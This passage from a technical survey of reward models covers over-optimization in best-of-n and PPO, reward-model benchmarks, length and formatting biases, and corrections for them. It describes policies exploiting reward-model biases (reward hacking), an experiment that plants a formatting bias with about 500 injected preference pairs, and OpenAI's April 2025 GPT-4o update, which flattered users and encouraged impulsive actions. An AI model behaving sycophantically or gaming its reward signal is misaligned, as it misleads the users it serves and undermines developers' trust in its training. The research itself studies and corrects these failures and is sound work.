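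Aouad and colleagues also derive how strongly to optimize. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so in best-of-n sampling, n should be roughly proportional to that number. Their proof assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize to new responses, so this result is only a rough guide.

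In both studies, the gold score comes from another reward model. If the gold model and the model under test both favor long answers, selecting for length raises both scores, so the experiment can't detect the harm.

### Benchmarks that test selection

Pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a reward model finds one good response among many. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with both pairwise and best-of-n tests. In the best-of-n test, a reward model must score one good response above each of at least two worse ones. GPT-4 graded the responses, and its preferences matched those of human annotators about three quarters of the time.

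ArmoRM got 78.7% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.6% of the best-of-n lists. On harmlessness, it got 66.3% of the pairs and 49.7% of the lists right. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model, did almost as well on helpfulness (78.1% and 62.7%) and better on harmlessness (75.9% and 60.3%).

Most of this drop is expected, because the model has to get several comparisons right instead of one. If mistakes were independent, a model with 78.7% pairwise accuracy would rank the best response above two worse ones 62% of the time and above three 49% of the time. The best-of-n test is still useful for predicting how well reward models select responses in practice. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The best-of-n test generally predicted the resulting ranking of reward models better than the pairwise test did, and RewardBench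 predicted it poorly.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems and code with unit tests, so they didn't need a language model judge. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt and plotted how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. A curve that peaks early and then falls indicates over-optimization. Many reward models showed this pattern on MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems.

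In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an accompanying post, the same researchers publish scores for individual models, including a baseline that ranks responses by length alone:

| Reward model | Best-of-K score, average of five tasks | Separates correct from incorrect code (0.5 is chance) | Agrees with people on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 66.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.574 | 0.506 | 59.3% |
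| ArmoRM | 0.567 | 0.538 | 60.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.566 | 0.523 | 62.4% |
| Length only | 0.473 | 0.330 | 59.8% |

(The middle column is the area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that a correct program scores above an incorrect one.)

On hard chatbot prompts, choosing the longer response matches human preferences about as often as ArmoRM or Nemotron does, but on code the longer program is usually the wrong one. A reward model that learned its preference for length from chatbot votes could therefore pass a test based on such votes and then select worse programs as n grows. The two multi-objective models are only slightly better than chance on code, and the single-score Skywork model is no better.

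### Whether attribute scores protect against over-optimization

The argument for attribute scores is that a response would have to exploit errors in several heads at once to earn an undeserved high score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* argues that a policy can't raise the overall score just by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. This protection works if the heads make different errors.

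Suppose five heads share a bias toward length, so that each outputs quality plus half the length, plus a separate error with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting the best of 16 responses with one head gains 1.18 in quality and 0.59 in length. Selecting with the average of all five gains 1.47 in quality and 0.73 in length. Averaging cancels much of the separate errors, which increases the gains in quality and length by the same factor.

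The paper tests the idea with SMORM, a reward model that has both kinds of output on one backbone. One head gives a single score and learns from preference pairs. The others predict attribute ratings. All of them train together with the backbone, using the sum of the two usual losses:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top (h_c - h_r)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W_M^\top h - r \big\|^2$$

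Here $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and $w_S$ and $W_M$ are the weights of the single-score head and the attribute heads. The attribute heads predict the ratings $r$ from the hidden state $h$ of a rated response. The two parts can use different responses, so a developer with many preference pairs and few ratings can use all of this data.

After training, a developer can rank responses with the single-score head (SMORM-F), with the average of the attribute heads (SMORM-L), or with the average of both (SMORM-M).

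The main experiment used gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google, as both the backbone and the policy. The preference pairs came from an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset, and the ratings came from HelpSteer2, restricted to examples that also appear among the pairs. The policy answered prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, because reward models often do worse on prompts unlike their training data. A 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback supplied the gold score. For best-of-n, the researchers used 1,000 prompts and raised n from 1 to 405, which increased the KL divergence from 0 to 5. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO) with 20,000 prompts and no KL penalty.

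They compared SMORM with four alternatives:

- **A plain single-score model.** In best-of-n, it beat the combination of two separate models described below.
- **GRM**, a single-score model whose backbone also keeps practicing text generation. Its gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n as n increased.
- **ODIN**, which has one head for quality and one for length. Its gold score rose modestly in best-of-n but fell during PPO.
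- **Two separate models**, one single-score and one with attribute heads, whose scores the researchers averaged. The gold score rose steadily in both settings and ended above GRM's and ODIN's, but in best-of-n this pair did worse than the plain single-score model.

SMORM-F and SMORM-M did clearly better than all four in both settings. Joint training helped, but adding the scores of a separately trained attribute model to those of a single-score model made best-of-n selection worse.

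The likely reason is that the separate attribute model was weak. In a related test, a gemma-2B model trained only on HelpSteer2 ratings ranked 55.8% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Joint training raised the attribute heads' accuracy to 65.4%. Averaging a good scorer with a poor one can easily make selection worse. Suppose the good one outputs quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the poor one outputs 0.2 times quality plus an independent error of the same size. Choosing the best of 16 responses then raises expected quality by 1.25 with the good scorer alone, but by 1.14 with the average of the two.

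SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M even though it doesn't use the attribute scores to rank responses. The protection therefore seems to come from training the backbone on the ratings rather than from using several scores to select responses. To explain this, the paper proves that, under its assumptions, a high single score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. But the guarantee applies to predicted ratings, so a fluent wrong answer that all the heads rate highly also satisfies it.

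It is also unclear whether separate attributes matter here, or whether any additional ratings would have the same effect. SMORM's training data included ratings that the plain single-score model's data did not. A version trained on preference pairs plus a single overall rating would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't test one.

SMORM can help even when there is no decline to prevent. When the researchers repeated the test on unfamiliar prompts with Mistral-7B as the reward model's backbone, neither the plain model nor GRM showed clear over-optimization, but SMORM still reached higher gold scores. In a separate test on familiar prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with SMORM-F to the one trained with the plain model 75.7% of the time and to the one trained with GRM 69.5% of the time. GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, however, so longer answers may account for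 some of those wins.

### Filtering responses to different prompts

Best-of-n compares responses to one prompt. Developers also build training sets by pooling responses to many prompts and keeping, say, the highest-scoring 30%. This requires the scores for different prompts to be comparable.

Suppose raters give grades of 4 and 3 to two responses to prompt A, and grades of 2 and 1 to two responses to prompt B. A developer who wants the two best responses overall should keep both responses to A, for an average grade of 3.5. If the reward model predicts the grades perfectly except for adding 10 points to both responses to B, choosing the higher-scoring response to each prompt still selects the better one. But a filter that keeps the two highest-scoring responses across both prompts will keep both responses to B, for an average grade of 1.5.

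Pairwise training can't correct this error, because the gap between the two answers to B is still 1, but training on ratings can. For the responses to one prompt, the mean squared error of the predicted ratings splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

Here $e_j$ is the difference between the predicted and actual rating of response $j$, $\bar e$ is the average error, $\bar r$ is the average prediction and $\bar h$ is the average rating. The first part measures errors in the gaps between responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average rating. For prompt B the first part is 0 and the second is 100, so training would quickly remove the extra 10 points.

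### What happens when a developer removes the prompt's level

If a prompt's average score were just an arbitrary constant, subtracting it should improve the filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with Poolwise, their method for measuring the quality of a filtered set. They took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each and had six reward models select the best 30% (454 responses). Then they subtracted each prompt's average score and selected again. They estimated that average from 12 newly generated responses, so that no candidate affected its own baseline.

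Best-of-n would make the same choices before and after the subtraction, but the filtered sets got worse for all six models. Three are single-score models trained on pairs. The other three are ArmoRM, URM and DPA (the Mistral-7B model for directional preference alignment), scored on their helpfulness heads alone. The average ratings in this table follow from the changes and shortfalls that the researchers report:

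| Reward model | Training | Average rating, raw scores | Average rating, prompt average removed | Change | Responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 | 28% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.24 | −0.07 | 23% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.97 | −0.26 | 50% |
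| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.05 | −0.15 | 38% |

Ratings run from 0 to 4. Random selection would average 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73.

This happens because some HelpSteer prompts have mostly good responses and others have mostly poor ones. In the four-response example, subtracting each prompt's average gives the better answer to A the same score as the better answer to B. The filter then keeps one answer from each prompt, and the average grade of the kept answers falls from 3.5 to 3. With the real models, the filter also kept 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers after the subtraction.

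Surprisingly, the score levels of the models trained on pairs were useful, even though their loss doesn't require it. This is plausibly because the same network scores responses to every prompt. If it learns that vague or mistaken text loses comparisons, it will give low scores to all the responses to a prompt that produces mostly such text.

With raw scores, the three models trained on ratings selected the best sets, as expected from the mathematics. But they led by only a few hundredths of a point, and ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer ratings, which gave them an advantage on this test.

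Ranking errors within prompts mattered much less than how many responses were taken from each prompt. Changing those numbers, while keeping every ranking the same, could have improved the raw selections by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only another 0.04 to 0.06. A benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt therefore doesn't measure most of what makes a good filter.

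Two other datasets gave similar results. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, the subtraction lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it lowered the average share of key facts covered for five of the six models and hardly changed it for the sixth, ArmoRM. But in HelpSteer2, average human ratings barely differ between prompts, so the level is of little use, and large differences in a model's average scores would mostly cause filtering errors.

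### Training a model to get the level right

A controlled experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provides better evidence that ratings help. They trained three versions of a Qwen3 model on HelpSteer ratings. One learned each prompt's correct average rating, one learned averages shuffled between prompts, and one learned only the differences between responses.

With 1.7 billion parameters, the correct version selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by the version trained only on differences, and 0.11 higher than those chosen by the shuffled version. The results were similar with 0.6 billion parameters, and the correct version did best with all five random seeds at both sizes. Although the version trained only on differences was a worse filter than the correct version, it was slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3% for the larger model).

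In another experiment, the researchers trained on HelpSteer2 pairs and included a Bradley-Terry model. The version trained on correct ratings selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry model selected.

Even a good filter can fail if a developer reuses a fixed cutoff on other data. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Fixed cutoffs do appear in practice. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search*, use ArmoRM's score to guide a program that removes private details from a text. The program stops once a rewrite passes a fixed cutoff, so if ArmoRM scores one kind of text higher overall, the program will accept worse rewrites of it.

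The Poolwise results for ArmoRM's helpfulness head may not hold for its combined score, because differences between prompts account for more of the variation in that score.

A higher average rating also doesn't guarantee a better training set. A filter that favors prompts with good answers will tend to drop the prompts that are hardest for the policy, which may be the ones it most needs training on. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned some models on data filtered by raw scores and others on data filtered by scores with the prompt averages removed, and detected no difference between the resulting models.

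## Preference data, policy training and the biases they pass on

Developers who train a policy on preference pairs use low-scoring responses as examples of what to avoid, whereas a filter discards them. A reward model's bias therefore affects both the preferred and the rejected response in every pair.

### How scores become preference pairs

A common way to build pairs for DPO and related methods is to sample several responses from the policy, then take the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the responses vary. Because the responses come from the policy, the pairs cover the kind of text it generates.

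Pairing the best response with the worst gives a clear contrast in quality, but also in whatever else raises the score. Suppose again that the score is quality plus half the length, with quality and length independent. On average, the best of five responses then scores 2.33 standard deviations above the worst, with quality 2.08 standard deviations higher and length 1.04 higher. The longer response is therefore the preferred one in nearly 80% of the pairs used to train the policy, even though length adds nothing to quality.

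This step also discards the attribute scores. A multi-objective reward model may have ranked one response first for its correctness and another for its bold text, but a developer who keeps only the pairs can no longer tell why each ranked first.

### SimPO and ArmoRM's labels

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r) - \gamma\right)$$

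where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. Dividing by $|y|$ turns the log-probability of the whole response into an average per token.

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The rejected response has the higher total log-probability, −120 against −200, because it is shorter. If its log-probability stayed the same, training would have to raise the chosen response's average above −0.6 to give the chosen response the higher total. The chosen response's average is already higher by 0.2. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, the loss based on average log-probability is 1.31, and it falls to 0.69 when the difference in averages reaches 0.3.

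When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, one Mistral-7B policy's average output grew from 1,868 characters to 2,345, while a second Mistral policy's shrank from 2,193 to 2,067. Both policies did much worse against the benchmark's comparison model, so the division helps even where it doesn't shorten responses.

The main experiments used labels from PairRM, a model that compares responses two at a time. In July 2024, the researchers repeated the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiment with ArmoRM's labels. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge each policy response against its own response to the same prompt. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate how often the policy would win if the two responses were equally long.

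| Training method | Source of labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 26.0% | 25.3% | 1,920 |
| DPO | PairRM | 40.3% | 37.9% | 1,883 |
| DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2% | 47.5% | 2,000 |
| SimPO | PairRM | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1,825 |
| SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7% | 47.5% | 1,777 |

ArmoRM's labels produced better policies than PairRM's with both DPO and SimPO. For SimPO, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. The two policies trained on ArmoRM's labels have the same raw win rate, but DPO made responses 4% longer than the original model's, while SimPO made them 7% shorter. The change in length therefore depends on the training method as well as the reward model.

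These win rates don't show whether ArmoRM passed on its other biases to the policy. The length-controlled rate corrects only for length, and both ArmoRM and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, strongly prefer bold text. If training made the policy use more bold text, the judge would probably score its responses higher.

The gains in chat also came with losses in other skills. On grade-school math, the original Llama model scored 78.5% and the SimPO policy trained on ArmoRM's labels scored 57.4%. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, the score fell from 61.7% to 54.9%. The labels alone did not cause these drops, because a policy trained with a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) scored 77.0% on math and 62.3% on MMLU. Its length-controlled win rate was 44.6%, compared with 53.7% for the policy trained at the higher rate.

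Google's Gemma-2-9B-it didn't show this trade-off. After SimPO training on ArmoRM's labels, its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its math and MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original. Its responses grew by 17%, from 1,571 characters to 1,833, so SimPO doesn't always prevent growth in length.

The Gemma policy is also the only one here that Meng and colleagues submitted to Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous responses. Its rank rose from 36th to 25th, which put it first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the improvement is not just an artifact of GPT-4 Turbo's judging. But on AlpacaEval 2 the policy scored 72.4% and a version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the policy's 25th place among users. The automatic benchmark probably exaggerated the gain.

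### Objectives left out of the labels

With a multi-objective reward model, a developer can choose which qualities decide the labels. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, tested what happens to the qualities left out. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and based the preferences on a mixture of two of ArmoRM's attribute scores:

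$$s = \alpha r_1 + (1-\alpha) r_2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

After training, the policies were scored on 128 prompts using five of ArmoRM's outputs. Only two of these, helpfulness and correctness, had been part of training. Policies trained with DPO dropped noticeably on the other three, which were honesty, coherence and an output labeled "ArmoRM", presumably the combined score.

This is somewhat surprising, because ArmoRM's attribute scores tend to rise and fall together, so training for helpfulness should raise the honesty score too. But that correlation describes ordinary responses, and it may no longer hold as training moves the policy toward responses that raise the two selected scores. The experiment can't show whether the responses really became less honest, since ArmoRM supplied both the training signal and the test scores.

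Sahu and Wells found similar drops with REBEL, a method that uses the size of the score gap as well as its direction. It minimizes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right] - (r_1 - r_2)\right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy before the current update, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are now the scores of the two responses, and $\eta$ is a constant. If $\eta$ is 1 and the first response scores 0.5 points higher, the update aims to make it 1.65 times as likely relative to the second. If a bias adds 0.2 to the gap, the target becomes 2.01. DPO would ignore this error because the order hasn't changed, while REBEL trains the policy to reproduce it.

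The drops were smaller with "distributionally robust" versions of both methods, which train the policy to handle preferences somewhat different from those in the data. One version weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a constant, so the pairs with the highest loss count most.

A smaller experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, shows the trade-off more clearly. The training score weighted anger at 10% and fear at 90%, as measured by an emotion classifier. Policies trained with DPO and REBEL scored well on that mixture, but their scores fell in a straight line as the test mixture moved toward anger. A weighted sum always produces a straight line here because a finished policy has a fixed average score for each quality. For example, a policy that averages 0.8 for fear and 0.2 for anger scores 0.74 on the training mixture and 0.26 when the weights are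 reversed, while a policy that averages 0.6 on both scores 0.60 either way.

With best-of-n, a developer can change the weights and immediately rerank the same candidates. After policy training, changing the weights requires training again, because the old weights have already shaped the policy's outputs.

Preferences learned from ArmoRM's labels can still carry over to human judgments. In a third experiment, Sahu and Wells sampled ten responses per prompt, dropped duplicates and anything over 1,024 tokens, and paired ArmoRM's highest- and lowest-scoring responses to train policies. They tested the policies on pairs from a different dataset, which people had labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO had shifted probability toward the response people preferred in about 72% of pairs for a 1B policy and 73% for an 8B one. The best robust version of REBEL reached 77% and 78%. Some of this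 may reflect length, since people in this kind of data choose the longer response somewhat more than half the time. The test also measures the probability the policy assigns to existing text, which is only indirect evidence about what it writes.

### From 500 biased pairs to a biased policy

Zhang and colleagues followed a formatting bias through the whole chain, from the preference data to the reward model to the policy. They started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point and removed every example with bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the chosen one had the formatting. They trained single-score reward models on the results and measured how often each one preferred a formatted response to the same response without formatting:

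| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

(Each row after the first combines two models, one trained with added bold pairs and one with added list pairs.)

The largest addition in the table is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect partly because the two responses in each pair differ only in formatting. In an ordinary pair, the responses differ in many ways, and the reward model can lower its loss by learning any of them. The researchers had also removed all the other examples with bold text or lists, so nothing in the data contradicted the new pairs. An ordinary dataset would include many formatted responses that lost, so 500 biased pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

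A further experiment tested whether policies exploit the bias. It used a reward model trained with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, which preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. With best-of-n on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of selected responses containing bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and those containing lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases are modest because best-of-n can only choose among responses the policy already writes.

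Training changed the policy much more. For this test, Zhang and colleagues started from a different version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. They compared three methods:

- **Offline DPO** samples five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, pairs the best with the worst, and trains on all the pairs at once.
- **Iterative DPO** splits the prompts into three sets of 20,000 and samples new responses from the updated policy before each round.
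- **PPO**, the reinforcement learning method, scores the policy's new responses throughout training.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Both DPO methods used the same number of reward model scores, but iterative DPO produced more than six times as much bold text. A simple calculation helps explain why. If 0.4% of responses contain bold text, a set of five includes at least one for about 2% of prompts, so few pairs can reward it. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy was about as biased as the one trained with offline DPO. At 4.2%, a set of five includes bold text for about 19% of prompts, and at 26.9%, for about 79%. Each round thus gives the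 next one more opportunities to reward the formatting. (The calculation assumes that bold text is equally likely for every prompt.)

The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose along with the formatting, from 10.2% to 20.7%, 28.3% and 33.1% over the three rounds. Some of the improvement may be real, since math accuracy also rose slightly, from 76.9% to 80.5%. But the benchmark's judge is a version of GPT-4, and Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 reverses its ranking of two responses after bold text is added to the lower-ranked one. In one example, both responses correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow, and the bold text alone changes which one GPT-4 prefers.

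The iterative DPO and PPO runs used only deliberately biased reward models, so they don't show how much a reward model without the added biased pairs would have increased formatting. Other results suggest it would have done so to some extent. Offline DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct made bold text and lists more common even when the reward model had no added pairs. Other researchers had earlier trained the same starting model using iterative DPO and an ordinary reward model, and the resulting policy used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

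The reward models in this experiment each output a single score. Separate attribute heads would protect a policy only if the combined score responded less to formatting, but ArmoRM prefers bold text more strongly than any reward model in the injection experiment does.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, so it matters whether accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance. Liu and colleagues tested this for RM-Bench with four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset, and the four policies trained against them with PPO. The correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and the policies' performance in math, code and safety was 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, it was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

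A p-value of 0.07 means that if there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 7% of the time. The reported p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 data points, from four policies in three domains. At that size, a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.85, and one of 0.21 with anything from about −0.4 to 0.7. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 12 points were independent, when each policy contributes three. The analysis also used Hard accuracy for math and safety but Normal accuracy for code, a reasonable choice that still left some freedom in fitting the data. The result is encouraging for RM-Bench, but it doesn't establish that RM-Bench predicts policy performance better than RewardBench does.

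They also checked whether a reward model's resistance to style carries over to the policy trained with it. They measured how much each policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, dropped when the evaluation controlled for length and Markdown. The drop was smaller for policies whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat. The comparison covered only four policies, but the result agrees with the injection experiment.

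Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-n sampling but predict PPO results less reliably. Some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but produced weaker policies after PPO because they came from a different model family than the policy. The researchers conclude that picking the top scorer on a benchmark isn't enough for reinforcement learning, and that the reward model should be built on a model of the same lineage as the policy.

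One plausible explanation is that best-of-n selects from the policy's ordinary responses, while PPO keeps pushing the policy toward new ones. A reward model built on a language model related to the policy may judge those new responses more reliably. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama-based reward models tend to favor text from Llama policies.

The mismatch seems to matter less when the reward model only labels pairs. ArmoRM is built on Llama 3, yet its labels greatly improved the Gemma policy in the SimPO experiments. Those labels came from a single round with at most five responses per prompt, so the policy had little chance to learn to produce text that ArmoRM misjudges.

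### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

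OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, and that the relative weights of these signals shape how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

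OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and the new user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the user-feedback signal gets 30% of the total weight, the honest answer's lead shrinks to $0.7 \times 1.0 - 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.25$. The honest answer still ranks first, so best-of-n would still choose it.

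The size of the honest answer's lead in reward also affects reinforcement learning. Suppose the two answers were equally likely before training and the KL penalty has $\beta = 0.2$. The best policy then gives the flattering answer 0.7% of the time if the honest answer's reward is 1.0 higher, and 22% of the time if it is 0.25 higher.

OpenAI also says that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. Testing changes separately can mislead. By the same arithmetic, if each of three changes reduces the honest answer's lead by 0.3, any one of them raises the share of flattering answers from 0.7% to about 3%, but all three together raise it to about 38%. A developer who adjusts several reward weights therefore has to test the final combination for the behaviors that the old weights suppressed.

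OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a release.

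This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not include a controlled comparison, such as a version of the update trained without the feedback signal. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Its account of what its engineers changed is credible, but it is unknown how much of the problem the new reward caused.

An outside commentary, *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, criticizes OpenAI for never promising to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and argues for using them only to assess models. That would remove the direct incentive to flatter, but it wouldn't make the assessment reliable. OpenAI's user trial already relied partly on those ratings, and its results favored the sycophantic model.

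## Correcting a biased score and testing the correction

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can retrain the model on better data or correct the scores it already gives. Most corrections estimate how much the score depends on one feature, such as length, and remove that part. Developers usually test the corrected score on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses. But a policy trained on the corrected score produces new responses, and the correction may not work on those.

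### A separate head for length

ODIN, a reward model from 2024, has two heads on one backbone, one for quality and one for length. The length head needs no raters because a program can count tokens. For a preference pair, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big((q_c + \ell_c) - (q_r + \ell_r)\big) + |\rho(q, L)| - \rho(\ell, L)$$

Here $q$ and $\ell$ are the outputs of the quality and length heads, the subscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses, $L$ is the number of tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the sum of the two heads. The other terms push the quality head toward zero correlation with length and the length head toward high correlation with it. After training, the developer discards the length head and ranks responses by $q$.

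Suppose a chosen response outscores the rejected one by 1.5 points in total, and 0.9 of those points come from the length head. Without that head, the chosen response leads by 0.6. If the length head had contributed 1.8 points, the quality head would score the rejected response higher by 0.3.

ODIN reports that its quality score was almost uncorrelated with length and that the policies trained on it improved. In the later comparison with SMORM, however, ODIN's gold score fell during PPO. A score uncorrelated with length can still have other errors, and that experiment had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy exploited them. ODIN's loss also treats every correlation with length as a bias. If the longer answers in a batch really are better, some of the information about their quality ends up in the length head, which is discarded.

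### Subtracting the length trend

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), by Zeyu Huang and co-authors, describes a correction for a finished reward model. The developer scores many responses and fits a smooth curve $\hat f$ to the score as a function of length. The fit uses local regression (LOESS), which runs a small regression around each length, so the curve can bend. The corrected score is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat f(L(y))$$

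In the Schrödinger's cat example, the short correct answer scored 4.48 and the longer wrong one scored 4.66. If the fitted curve rises by 0.25 points between their two lengths (an invented figure), the correct answer moves ahead by 0.07. The correct answer also led a version of the same sentence containing "entanglement" by 0.01, but the method can't widen that lead because the two are nearly the same length.

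FiMi-RM, developed by Zhao and colleagues, also starts from an ordinary reward model. They train a small second network to fit their curve of score against length, then use it to remove the length-dependent part of the reward. They report higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose policies, with no loss of performance.

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the LOESS calibration on five reward models, four of them recent. They pooled responses to AlpacaEval prompts and measured the correlation between score and length. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the calibration nearly eliminated the correlation it was designed to remove.

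The result was much worse within prompts, where best-of-n selection takes place. On AlpacaEval, all four recent models had negative correlations after the calibration, and three of these were further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, all five models had positive correlations after the calibration, and those of the recent models had grown. The effect on the selected responses was mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

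The invented example about the capital of Australia and how a bill becomes law shows how this happens. Within each prompt, shorter answers already score higher, but a line fitted to all six answers rises by 0.0079 points per word because the prompt that needs long answers has higher scores. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation between length and score to exactly zero, but it also raises the 200-word answer's lead over the 300-word one from 0.4 points to 1.19, which nearly triples the existing penalty for the extra 100 words.

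The developer can avoid this mistake by fitting the trend within prompts, which means subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting. In the example, the slope is then −0.0046 points per word, and removing the trend leaves the 200-word and 300-word answers only 0.06 points apart. But the two word-count ranges still need different corrections, and the short answers about Australia keep most of their length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues recommend the within-prompt version because it doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

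### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal representation instead of its output. For length, they use the correct math answers described earlier, each in a concise and a padded version. They average the final hidden states of the padded answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and rescale the difference to length 1. The result, $p$, is the direction in which the hidden state moves when an answer gets wordier. They then remove that direction from the hidden state $h$ of any new response:

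$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

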